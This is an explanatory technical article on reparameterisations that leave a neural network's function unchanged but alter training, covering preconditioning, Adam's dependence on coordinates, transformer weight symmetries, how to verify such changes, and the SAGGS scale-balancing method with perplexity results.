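# Reparameterisations that change how a neural network trains but not what it computes

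## What it means to change a network's parameters but not its function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes an input, such as a sentence or an image, as a list of numbers, multiplies that list by matrices of weights, passes the results through simple nonlinear functions and returns a prediction. Training is the search for weights that make the predictions good. Different weights usually give different predictions, but not always. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, each attention layer compares positions in a text using the product of two weight matrices, the query matrix and the key matrix. Doubling every entry of one and halving every entry of the other leaves their product unchanged, so every prediction stays the same.

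A function-preserving reparameterisation is a change to a network's weights, or to the coordinates that store them, that leaves the network's output the same for every input. Training may still go differently afterwards, because it uses gradients, which depend on the weights and coordinates used to represent the function.

### Gradients and two update rules

The loss, L, is a single number that measures how bad the predictions are on the training data. Put all the weights into one long vector w. The gradient g is the vector of slopes of the loss: its entry gᵢ = ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises when the weight wᵢ alone increases. An optimiser is a rule for turning gradients into changes of the weights, and the simplest one is gradient descent:

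wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ

Here t counts the steps from 1, gₜ is the gradient at the current weights wₜ, and the learning rate η is a small positive number that scales each step. In practice each gradient comes from a small random batch of the data, and the same rule is then called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Most language models train with Adam or a close variant of it. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, gave the rule as follows:

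mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

The vector m is a running average of recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. The numbers β₁ and β₂ (0.9 and 0.999 by default) set how slowly the influence of older values decays in these averages. Both averages start at zero and would be too small in the early steps, so the third line divides them by a correction. Here β₁ᵗ means β₁ to the power t. The constant ε (10⁻⁸ by default) prevents division by zero. The square, square root and division apply entry by entry, so each weight has its own effective step size.

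On the first step, the corrections give m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so weight i moves by η gᵢ/(|gᵢ| + ε), which is almost exactly η downhill, however steep the slope. The gradient's scale also cancels on later steps because, as Kingma and Ba point out, multiplying every gradient by a constant multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by that constant, leaving the step the same.

### A change of coordinates is a preconditioner

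A basis is a set of reference directions, and a vector's coordinates are the amounts of each direction that add up to it. If a town is three kilometres east and four north of here, turning the map's axes by 45 degrees changes the town's coordinates but not its location. A change of basis multiplies the coordinates by an invertible matrix. If the matrix is orthogonal, meaning that its transpose is its inverse, the change is a rotation (reflections count as rotations here).

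Suppose a program stores a vector φ instead of w, and computes w = Pφ, with P fixed and invertible, whenever the network needs its weights. The network can represent exactly the functions it could before. Now run gradient descent on φ. Each φⱼ enters wᵢ with strength Pᵢⱼ, so by the chain rule

∂L/∂φⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ)(∂wᵢ/∂φⱼ) = Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ gᵢ

In matrix form, the gradient for φ is Pᵀg. One step therefore takes φ to φ − η Pᵀg. Multiply through by P to see what has happened to the actual weights:

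w → w − η P Pᵀ g

Computing the gradient in the new coordinates introduces P once, and converting the step back to the old coordinates introduces it again.

A preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adaptive Moment Optimization via Preconditioner Diagonalization*, write the general update with a preconditioner C, which reduces to ordinary gradient descent when C is the identity. Under gradient descent, storing the weights in new coordinates is equivalent to preconditioning with C = PPᵀ. This equivalence is exact at any step size, and Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls (2026), in *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations*, note that it also holds for stochastic gradients if both runs use the same batches. For a nonlinear change of variables, P becomes the matrix of partial derivatives ∂w/∂φ,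 which varies from point to point, and the equivalence is exact only in the limit of very small steps; *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) gives a three-line proof.

If P is a rotation, PPᵀ is the identity and gradient descent follows the same path as before. *Unnatural Algorithms in Machine Learning* (Goodbrake, 2023) shows that rotations and constant shifts are the only smooth changes of parameters with this property. Every symmetric positive definite matrix C equals PPᵀ for some P, such as the square root of C. For gradient descent, choosing a symmetric positive definite preconditioner is therefore equivalent to choosing coordinates.

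A two-weight example shows how much can hang on it. Take

L = ½(w₁² + 100 w₂²)

which is a long narrow valley with its lowest point at (0, 0). The gradient is (w₁, 100w₂), so each step multiplies w₁ by 1 − η and w₂ by 1 − 100η. Any η above 0.02 makes w₂ overshoot further every time. At η = 0.01 the second weight reaches zero at once, but the first shrinks by only 1% a step and needs about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of where it began. Now store w₂ as φ₂/10 and leave w₁ = φ₁. Since 100(φ₂/10)² = φ₂², the loss becomes

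L = ½(φ₁² + φ₂²)

This is a round bowl. Its gradient is φ, so one step with η = 1 reaches the minimum from any starting point. Here P = diag(1, 1/10), and the preconditioner is PPᵀ = diag(1, 1/100), whose diagonal entries are the inverses of the two curvatures, 1 and 100.

Mohammadigohari and Camps-Valls worked out a larger example of this. Their model is a piecewise-linear curve on a grid, stored either as its heights at the grid points or as the differences between neighbouring heights. The loss is a quadratic that penalises steepness. With 128 grid intervals, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest (the condition number) is about 6,700 in height coordinates, and gradient descent at its best fixed step size needs 27,629 iterations. In difference coordinates the ratio is 1 and one iteration is enough. That loss suits the difference coordinates perfectly, so the comparison favours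 them. When they added a term for fitting data, gradient descent needed 6,310 iterations in height coordinates and about 23 in difference coordinates. In a real network nobody knows the curvatures in advance, and they change during training.

### Three ways of applying a change

The most direct way to change a network's parameters but not its function is to edit the weights once, to an equivalent setting, and carry on training with the same program. This requires a symmetry in the architecture, since the same program has to compute the same function from different weights. Query and key matrices in a transformer have such a symmetry, as do several other pairs of matrices. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, gives a small example with two weights a and b, the function ab and the loss (ab)²/2. The settings (1, 1) and (2, ½) both give the function value 1. Their gradients are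 (1, 1) and (½, 2), so the doubled weight has half the slope and the halved weight has twice the slope. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step of gradient descent goes from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9), whose product is 0.81, and from (2, ½) to (1.95, 0.3), whose product is 0.585, so the two settings no longer compute the same function.

The PPᵀ rule also applies here. If replacing w by Sw never changes the loss, then training from Sw and multiplying the result by S⁻¹ gives the same path as training in coordinates with P = S⁻¹. Here S⁻¹ is diag(½, 2) and PPᵀ is diag(¼, 4). Starting from (1, 1), the preconditioned step ends at (0.975, 0.6), and the product is again 0.585.

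One can also store the weights in new coordinates throughout training, rather than moving them, and convert them in the forward pass, the computation that turns inputs into predictions, as in the derivation above. This needs no symmetry, because the conversion undoes the change. In *Faster Adaptive Optimization via Expected Gradient Outer Product Reparameterization*, DePavia, Cruzado and colleagues (2026) optimise the loss as a function of rotated parameters and multiply by the rotation at the end to recover ordinary weights. A full rotation is difficult even for a small GPT-2 language model, because its 125 million weights would require a matrix with 125 million rows and as many columns. The experiments in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) avoid such a large matrix by shuffling the weights, folding them into a three-dimensional block and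 rotating along each side.

One can also leave the network unchanged and transform the gradients inside the optimiser. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) compute the gradient g, rotate it to Rg, pass the result to Adam, rotate Adam's update back with Rᵀ, and apply it to the ordinary weights. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) does much the same in an optimiser named OrthoAdam, to stop a few coordinates of the network's internal vectors from growing far larger than the rest.

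For a fixed rotation R, storing rotated weights and rotating the gradients are the same algorithm. The stored parameters are φ = Rw, so w = Rᵀφ and P = Rᵀ. By the chain rule, the gradient for φ is Pᵀg = Rg, which is what Maes and colleagues pass to Adam. If Adam produces the update u, the stored version changes φ to φ − u, and therefore w to w − Rᵀu. The gradient version changes w to w − Rᵀu directly. Two runs that start from the same weights therefore have the same next gradient, running averages and update, and their weights stay the same throughout training, apart from rounding error. Nguyen and colleagues make the argument for whole weight matrices, with one rotation for the rows and another for the columns. When P is not a rotation, the equivalent gradient version multiplies the gradient by Pᵀ before passing it to the optimiser, then multiplies the resulting update by P.

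The word "fixed" matters because Nguyen and colleagues recompute their rotations every few hundred steps, and at each change Adam's averages m and v are still in the old coordinates. They concede that it is unclear whether these averages remain useful in the new coordinates. Staying faithful to the stored version would require converting the averages, which cannot be done exactly for v because the squares of the old entries do not determine the squares of the new ones.

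### Why Adam does not obey the same rule

The two methods are equivalent under any optimiser, but the formula PPᵀ does not always hold. Let N be the operation an optimiser applies to a gradient before taking a step. In the stored coordinates, the gradient is Pᵀg, the step is N(Pᵀg), and the weights move by −η P N(Pᵀg). Gradient descent has no N, so the weights move by −η PPᵀg. Adam divides by an elementwise square root after Pᵀ is applied and before P is, so the two matrices do not combine into PPᵀ.

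In the earlier valley, L = ½(w₁² + 100w₂²), the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 100). Adam's first step uses only the signs of these entries, so it subtracts η(1, 1) and moves straight towards the minimum. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the gradient in the new coordinates is (101, 99)/√2. Both entries are positive, so Adam again subtracts η(1, 1), but along the turned axes. In the original coordinates that step is η(0, √2), which changes only the second weight. PPᵀ is the identity for this rotation, so gradient descent subtracts η(1, 100) in the original coordinates with either set of axes, but Adam's step still changes.

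Stretching an axis also scales Adam's step by a different factor from the one the formula suggests. With w₂ = φ₂/10, the change that let gradient descent finish in one step, Adam subtracts η(1, 1) from φ, which is η(1, 1/10) in the original weights. The factor is 1/10, not 1/100. The change slows Adam down, at least from this starting point, because φ₂ has to go from 10 to 0 at the same pace as φ₁ goes from 1 to 0. Goodbrake attributes this failure to the square root. Dividing by v̂ instead of its square root would make the step 1/g on the first iteration, and the two factors of P would cancel for any stretching of single axes. Rotations would still change the path. In general, Adam's path is unaffected only by shifts, reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates.

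The full record of how gradients vary is a matrix, the running average of ggᵀ, whose off-diagonal entries track how the slopes of two weights vary together. Adam's v keeps only the diagonal, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, and the diagonal entries depend on the axes, so Adam's updates do too. DePavia and colleagues point out that the full-matrix form of Adagrad, a forerunner of Adam, does not depend on rotation, but it requires a matrix root at every step and few people use it.

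In an experiment from *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026), rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam reached by about a third of its size, but changed gradient descent's result by no more than rounding error. Adam therefore depends on the coordinates, but we can't infer from this which coordinates are good. The same paper found that the rotation caused no systematic gain or loss in how well Adam recovered its target, whereas in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry*, GPT-2 trained markedly worse under random rotations.

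### Axes, features and units

Coordinates matter for the vectors that pass through a network as well as for its weights. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a unit. People who try to work out what a network has learned would like these units to be meaningful. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe the network's internal vectors as combinations of features, which are properties of the input such as a curve in an image, each with its own direction in the space of possible vectors. A feature is axis-aligned if its direction lies mainly along one coordinate, so that one unit carries most of it. A selective unit responds to one feature, or a narrow class of inputs, and little else. A unit can carry an axis-aligned feature without being selective. If two features point in opposite directions along one axis, both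 are axis-aligned, but the unit responds to both.

A network's function often doesn't depend on which coordinate axes are used for its internal vectors. Elhage and colleagues give the example of multiplying the vectors that represent words by an invertible matrix M and the weights that follow by M⁻¹. The model computes the same function, but every coordinate now means something different. This generally fails if there is an elementwise nonlinearity between the two. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −√2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later rotation can turn that into (1, 0). Coordinate axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from other directions form a privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues were considering the architecture when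 they described the residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, as having no privileged basis. The Adam optimiser may also create one, since it treats every axis of the weights separately even where the function does not.

A layer with a thousand units has a thousand axes to inspect and infinitely many other directions. If features lie along the axes, interpretability researchers can find them by checking which inputs activate each unit. Some early units of the image network InceptionV1, for example, are clean curve detectors. Otherwise, researchers have to find the directions by other means, such as subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" to get a direction for gender.

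A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a unit is selective, but does not guarantee that it is. Elhage and colleagues write that units that each represent a single feature seem to be rare in large language models. They attribute this to superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has units by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, causing some interference. When this happens, no rotation can give every feature its own unit, because there are more features than units.

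## Which changes leave the function intact, and how to check

Nearly every function-preserving change works by inserting a matrix and its inverse. Suppose a network multiplies a vector x by A and later by B. Replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ leaves the product BA the same. If the network applies some operation f between the two multiplications, the change still works as long as f(Mz) = M f(z) for every z, because then BM⁻¹f(MAx) = BM⁻¹M f(Ax) = B f(Ax). The matrices M that can be used therefore depend on f.

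The table lists the main cases in a transformer. Each layer computes Wx + b, where x is a column vector and the bias b is a list of learned constants. M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of M.

| Change | First matrix and bias | Second matrix and bias | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder hidden units | W₁ → ΠW₁, b₁ → Πb₁ | W₂ → W₂Πᵀ | Π is a permutation |
| Rescale ReLU units | W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁ | W₂ → W₂D⁻¹ | D is diagonal and positive |
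| Rescale the linear path of SwiGLU | W_up → DW_up, b_up → Db_up | W₂ → W₂D⁻¹ | D is diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal |
| Query and key | W_Q → MW_Q, b_Q → Mb_Q | W_K → M⁻ᵀW_K, b_K → M⁻ᵀb_K | M is invertible, one per head |
| Value and output | W_V → NW_V, b_V → Nb_V | W_O → W_O N⁻¹ | N is invertible, one per head |
| Rotate the residual stream | W_out → QW_out, b_out → Qb_out | W_in → W_in Qᵀ | Q is orthogonal, and the normalisation has no gain |

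### Feed-forward blocks

A transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. In its simplest form, the feed-forward block multiplies its input by W₁, adds the bias b₁, applies the same nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by W₂. Those entries are the block's hidden units. Their order makes no difference, so swapping two rows of W₁, along with the matching entries of b₁ and columns of W₂, leaves the block's output unchanged for any elementwise function.

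ReLU also has a property called positive homogeneity, which means that ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) whenever c > 0. Each unit can have its own factor c. An example network has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output. The first unit has incoming weights (1, −1) and bias 1, the second has incoming weights (2, 1) and bias −3, the outgoing weights are (3, −2) and the output bias is 0.5. For the input (2, 1), the units compute 2 − 1 + 1 = 2 and 4 + 1 − 3 = 2 before ReLU, so the output is 3·2 − 2·2 + 0.5 = 2.5. For the input (1, 0), they compute 2 and −1, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and the output is 3·2 + 0.5 = 6.5.

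We now multiply the first unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 and the second's by ½, and divide each unit's outgoing weight by the same factor. The incoming weights become (4, −4) and (1, ½), the biases 4 and −1.5, and the outgoing weights (0.75, −4). The input (2, 1) gives pre-activations of 8 and 1, and the output is 0.75·8 − 4·1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The input (1, 0) gives pre-activations of 8 and −0.5, and the output is again 6.5.

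Small mistakes here can change the function. Leaving the hidden biases at 1 and −3 changes the output for (2, 1) to 4.25. Multiplying the first unit by −1 on both sides, while leaving the second alone, gives −3.5 because ReLU now removes a value it used to keep.

Many language models use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, but scaling GELU's input doesn't scale its output by the same factor. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, and scaling z also changes that probability. If the two units above use GELU, the output for (2, 1) is 2.45 before the rescaling and 3.13 after it. Kim therefore leaves GELU blocks out of the list of exact pairs.

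SwiGLU, which many newer models use, computes W₂[Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)], where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and Swish is another smooth nonlinear function. The W_up path is linear, so a row of W_up can be multiplied by any nonzero factor, even a negative one, if the matching column of W₂ is divided by the same factor. The rows of W_gate can't be rescaled this way because their outputs pass through Swish. The hidden units can still be reordered if the rows of W_gate, the rows of W_up and the columns of W₂ are all reordered in the same way.

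Some models replace the feed-forward block with several alternatives, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Each expert has its own factors, as Kim notes, and the router is unchanged. Kim excludes Mamba, a design that replaces attention with a recurrence, because its step size depends nonlinearly on the input.

### Attention heads

An attention block runs several heads in parallel. Each head uses the matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V to compute a query, a key and a value at every position in the text. It scores pairs of positions by the product qᵀk, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, averages the values with those weights, and multiplies the result by W_O.

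Changing q to Mq and k to M⁻ᵀk leaves the score unchanged, because qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = qᵀk. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix, as described earlier, is the case M = 2I. Both biases have to change too, because they are part of the query and the key.

On the value side, applying a matrix N to every value also applies it to their weighted average, and replacing W_O with W_O N⁻¹ cancels it. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that W_O and W_V affect the head's output only through their product, W_O W_V. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, a 2025 paper on merging models, explains that attention allows a larger choice of matrices because there is no elementwise activation between the paired matrices. M and N can't mix different heads, since each head computes its own attention weights, but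 whole heads can swap places, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains.

Grouped-query attention saves memory by making several query heads share one key head and one value head. All the queries in a group must then use the same M, because the group has only one key matrix to carry M⁻ᵀ. The output matrices of the group must likewise share one N. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that these changes and reorderings are the only ones that preserve the function of grouped-query attention in isolation, provided that the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same attention matrix.

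Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) allow fewer changes. They split the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to its position in the text, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes qᵀRk, where R depends on the distance between the two positions, so M must commute with R at every distance. M may rotate each pair and scale its two coordinates equally, but it can't mix pairs. The key takes the same rotation and the inverse scaling. Multiplying every query by one nonzero number and dividing every key by it still preserves the scores, because a scalar commutes with every matrix.

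*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free numbers in the query–key change. Without RoPE or grouped queries, there are D² for each of H heads of dimension D. With both, there are D for each of G groups. For 32 heads of dimension 128 in 8 groups, the count falls from 524,288 to 1,024. RoPE doesn't act on the values, so it doesn't restrict N, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) points out.

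### The residual stream

All blocks share the residual stream, so a change of basis there must be applied to every block at once. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that rotating the stream by any rotation Q leaves the function intact in a transformer with a suitable normalisation, provided the weights change to match. To make this change, one multiplies the vector for each input token, any position vectors, and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream by Q on the left, and every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ on the right. The reading matrices include the head, the last matrix, which turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. Their biases stay the same, because they are added to vectors outside the stream. *GLF-Q* (2026) gives the corresponding rules for image transformers, where the vectors for image patches and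 their biases rotate as well.

The matrix must be a rotation because of normalisation. RMSNorm, which many models apply before each block, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation leaves this size unchanged, even with the small constant RMSNorm adds to prevent division by zero. A general invertible matrix would stretch some vectors more than others, so the example from Elhage and colleagues, which allows any invertible matrix, only holds without normalisation.

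After normalising, RMSNorm usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain αᵢ. Because the gains can differ between coordinates, rotating the activations would generally change the function. To prevent this, the gains can be multiplied into the matrices that read the result, W_in → W_in diag(α), and the gains in RMSNorm set to one before rotating. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) avoids the problem by using a single gain for all coordinates, which commutes with any rotation.

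LayerNorm, the older alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and adds a learned offset β. Subtracting the mean removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1), and most rotations move that direction. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the token vectors and into the matrices and biases that write to the stream. Everything added to the stream then has mean zero, so the subtraction in LayerNorm has no effect and LayerNorm behaves like RMSNorm. The gains go into the next matrix as before, and the offset becomes an extra bias W_in β, calculated with the original W_in.

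Some architectures also normalise a block's output, with gains, just before adding it to the residual stream. No matrix then lies between the gains and the stream, so the gains can't be folded into one, and an arbitrary rotation of the stream doesn't preserve the function unless all the gains are equal.

Tied embeddings also need care, because one matrix E both supplies the token vectors and serves as the head. If each row of E is a token's vector, a rotation Q changes E to EQᵀ in both roles, so they stay tied. Folding the last normalisation's gain α into the head breaks the tie, because the head becomes E diag(α) while the token vectors don't change. One can store two separate matrices, but each will then receive its own gradient and they will diverge in training. In an RMSNorm model, one can instead keep the embeddings tied and place the matrix Q diag(α) Qᵀ between the last normalisation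 and the head.

All blocks must normally share one rotation Q because the skip connections carry the residual stream around each block unchanged. A different rotation in each block requires an extra matrix on the skip connection, which *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) adds. Q can also be a tall matrix with perpendicular columns of length one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses such matrices to widen the stream without changing the function.

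Engineers also use these rotations on trained models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream to line up with the directions in which it varies most, then delete the other directions. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its score on zero-shot tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove extreme coordinates so that a model can run on 4-bit numbers, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) learns rotations for the same kind of compression. *La RoSA* (2025) uses a separate rotation for each layer to make more of the activations negligible.

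### Rotating a hidden layer

Rotating the hidden units of a feed-forward block changes the function for the reason given earlier, but a test on only a few inputs can miss the change. If we rotate the hidden vector of the two-unit ReLU network clockwise by 45 degrees before the ReLU and rotate it back afterwards, the output is still correct for the input (2, 1). The hidden vector (2, 2) becomes (2.83, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back restores (2, 2) and the output is 2.5. For (1, 0), the vector (2, −1) becomes (0.71, −2.12). ReLU sets the second entry to zero, and rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5), so the output is 1 instead of 6.5.

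An invertible matrix can be moved from one side of a ReLU to the other only if it does no more than reorder the units and scale each by a positive factor. One can still rotate the activations h after the ReLU, since W₂h = (W₂Rᵀ)(Rh) for any rotation R, but the network must then compute Rh as a separate step. *GaugeQuant* encounters this limit at the last matrix of the feed-forward block.

Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, removes the limit by changing the activation function. An isotropic activation function changes a vector's length and keeps its direction:

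f(x) = σ(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

where σ is an ordinary function of one number, such as tanh. If R is a rotation, ‖Rx‖ = ‖x‖, so f(Rx) = σ(‖x‖) Rx/‖x‖ = R f(x). For example, (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and tanh(1) is 0.76, so f gives (0.46, 0.61). Rotating (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0) first gives (0.76, 0), which rotates back to (0.46, 0.61).

With such a function on both sides of a layer, Bird can make the layer diagonal. Any matrix W₂ can be written as RΛQᵀ, where R and Q are rotations and Λ is zero off its diagonal. Bird moves Qᵀ into the previous layer (W₁ → QᵀW₁, b₁ → Qᵀb₁) and R into the next (W₃ → W₃R), and changes the layer's own bias to Rᵀb₂. This leaves Λ as the layer's weight matrix, so each unit connects to a single unit in the next layer.

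Bird tried this on image classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 units. Diagonalising the layer between them changed the outputs on test images by about 0.0008%, which Bird attributes to rounding. Deleting units afterwards only approximates the original function. Deleting the 50 least important units changed the outputs by 3 to 4%, and deleting 75 changed them by about 60%. These experiments tested whether the function was preserved, and Bird does not claim that isotropic networks perform as well as ordinary ones.

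### How to check a change

A mistake in any of these changes can look like an effect of the new coordinates on training, so the check has to come before training. The first step is to convert the weights to double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits, and switch off dropout (the random zeroing of coordinates during training). The next is to make the change and compare the outputs of the original and changed networks on the same held-out inputs.

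A check needs many inputs, because a changed function can still match the original on one of them, as the rotated ReLU network did on (2, 1). It should compare outputs rather than average loss, since Bushnaq and colleagues point out that two different functions can have the same average loss on a dataset. They define a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of two networks, which is zero only if the networks agree on every input in the data. For language models, they suggest KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

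The outputs will rarely match exactly, because the changed network rounds different numbers. Repeating the comparison in single precision, which keeps about seven digits, shows how much of the difference is rounding. If the change is valid, the difference should be many orders of magnitude larger in single precision than in double. A forgotten bias gives nearly the same difference in both. Running the original network in both precisions also helps, because the gap between its outputs shows how much rounding error it normally produces.

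A fixed tolerance is an unreliable test because rounding error can vary with network depth. Kim measured how far gradient sizes differed from their predicted values in single precision. A valid change should produce only rounding error. For query–key rescaling, the largest relative error was below 10⁻⁶ in 12-layer networks but about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in 48-layer ones, so a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ would have rejected valid changes in the deeper networks. For GELU blocks, where the change is invalid, the largest relative error was between about 0.01 and 0.2. Matrices that stretch some directions far more than others also amplify rounding error, which is a reason to prefer rotations or mild rescalings.

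Reciprocal rescaling by a power of two allows a stricter test. Multiplying by such a factor changes only the exponent of a floating-point number, so the outputs should usually match to the last bit unless a number becomes too large or too small to store.

Comparing gradients is also useful because it can expose an embedding that is no longer tied, even when the outputs agree. If the change replaces w with Sw, the new gradient should be S⁻ᵀ times the old one. The halved slope of Kim's doubled weight is one case of this rule. The rule applies only to the loss on the data. Rescaling changes any penalty on the size of the weights, as Kim notes, but a rotation leaves the sum of their squares unchanged.

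Training the two networks is worthwhile only after checking that they compute the same function. If the change is a rotation, dropout on the residual stream has to stay off, because zeroing a rotated coordinate is different from zeroing an original one. Folding gains into matrices also changes which parameters the optimiser trains, so a fair comparison requires folding them in both networks and rotating only one.

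## Choosing scales among equivalent weights

Reciprocal rescaling multiplies one matrix, A, by c and its partner, B, by 1/c. The function stays the same, but during training one matrix changes more slowly and the other faster. The useful measure of speed is step size relative to matrix size, since a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

Under gradient descent, A's gradient and step become c times smaller while A itself becomes c times larger, so its step relative to its size shrinks by a factor of c². B's gradient and step grow by c while B shrinks by c, so its relative step grows by c². Adam cancels the change in the gradients and takes the same step as before, so the relative steps change only by a factor of c. With c = 10, A's relative step becomes 100 times smaller and B's 100 times larger under gradient descent, and under Adam both factors are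 10. Kim derives these factors for steps without weight decay, and for Adam with ε = 0. Changing the learning rate can't correct both relative steps, because a rate low enough for B slows A even further.

### Multipliers in front of a layer

A single matrix can also have its own scale. Suppose the program stores v and the network uses w = αv, where α is a fixed number. This is the earlier change of coordinates with P = αI, so PPᵀ = α²I and gradient descent trains w at an effective learning rate of α²η. Adam with ε = 0 cancels one factor of α, as it did for the stretched axis in the valley, so its effective learning rate is αη. With α = ¼, gradient descent trains w at a sixteenth of the nominal rate and Adam at a quarter.

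This makes the multiplier α, the initial size of the stored weights v and the learning rate partly interchangeable. If we multiply α by k and divide the initial v by k, the network starts with the same function. It also trains the same way if we divide the learning rate by k² for gradient descent, or by k for Adam. With Adam, we must also multiply ε by k. With AdamW, the variant of Adam that shrinks the weights directly at each step, we must multiply the weight decay coefficient by k as well.

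Maximal-update parametrisation (µP), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, sets each layer's multiplier, initial weight scale and learning rate so that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also works on a wide one. Each Adam step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, η, and the weights that feed one unit tend to move together, so the change in the unit's value grows with the number of weights. For hidden matrices, µP therefore makes Adam's learning rate inversely proportional to the width, so increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 divides the rate by four. Alternatively, one can keep the old rate, put a multiplier of ¼ in front of the matrix and start the stored weights four times larger.

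µP compares networks of different widths, which compute different functions. As Kim points out, reciprocal rescaling gives a whole family of equivalent weights at a single width, so choosing a parametrisation for each width still leaves room for two paired matrices to drift apart.

### Balancing the two matrices of a pair

Kim's remedy is Symmetry-Aware Gradient Geometry Stabilization (SAGGS), which periodically makes the two matrices of each pair equal in size. It measures size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The hard version works as follows:

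1. Train normally for a fixed number of steps, 100 in most of Kim's experiments.
2. For each pair that allows exact rescaling, compute the norms ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ and their ratio ρ = ‖A‖/‖B‖. Skip the pair if either norm is practically zero.
3. Divide A by √ρ and multiply B by √ρ, and rescale the biases that belong to the pair.
4. Continue training from the new weights.

If A and B have norms 8 and 2, then ρ = 4, so balancing halves A and doubles B, and both norms become 4. Of all the equivalent settings, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights, 4² + 4² = 32, compared with 8² + 2² = 68 before balancing. Balancing any equivalent setting gives this same result.

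Soft SAGGS makes only part of the correction. It replaces √ρ with ρ^(s/2), where s is a fraction, usually ½. In the example, it divides A by 4^(1/4), about 1.41, which gives norms of 5.66 and 2.83. The ratio falls from 4 to 2, and the next correction would take it to 1.41. Each correction multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by 1 − s.

Adam's stored averages are still in the old scale after either correction. If A is divided by d, its gradients become d times larger, so its entries of m should be multiplied by d and its entries of v, which average squared gradients, by d². B's entries of m and v should instead be divided by d and d². Unlike the rotations discussed earlier, a rescaling allows an exact conversion of v, because the square of each new gradient entry depends only on the square of the old one.

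By default, SAGGS doesn't convert these averages, so it needs no access to the optimiser's internals. This leaves the averages temporarily mismatched. At the usual settings, Adam's m adjusts to the larger gradients of A within about ten steps, but v can take hundreds, and in the meantime Adam's steps on A are too large. Soft SAGGS reduces the mismatch by changing the scale gradually.

Converting the averages matters most when two equivalent checkpoints have to train identically. Kim shows that they do if one applies hard balancing to both, converts or resets their averages, and then uses the same settings and data. After this treatment, the original GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and a rescaled copy trained identically. Without it, the copy's top prediction differed from the original's at 7.3% of held-out positions after 200 updates.

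Balancing is cheap. It reads and rescales each paired matrix once, and it does so only every 50 or 100 steps.

### What balancing gained in experiments

To test SAGGS, Kim first created an imbalance by multiplying one matrix of each chosen pair in layer ℓ by e^(0.2ℓ) and dividing the other by the same factor, counting layers from zero. In a 24-layer network, the factor rises from 1 in the first layer to about 100 in the last. Each comparison used seven random seeds, and the ordinary and balanced runs for each seed shared the same initial weights and data order. The table gives the mean perplexity on held-out text, a measure of prediction error in which lower is better.

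| Model and optimiser | Balancing | No edit, ordinary | No edit, balanced | Edited, ordinary | Edited, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101M parameters, AdamW | Hard | 22.88 | 22.91 | 23.28 | 22.90 |
| 31M parameters, AdamW | Soft | 20.83 | 20.81 | 21.58 | 20.80 |
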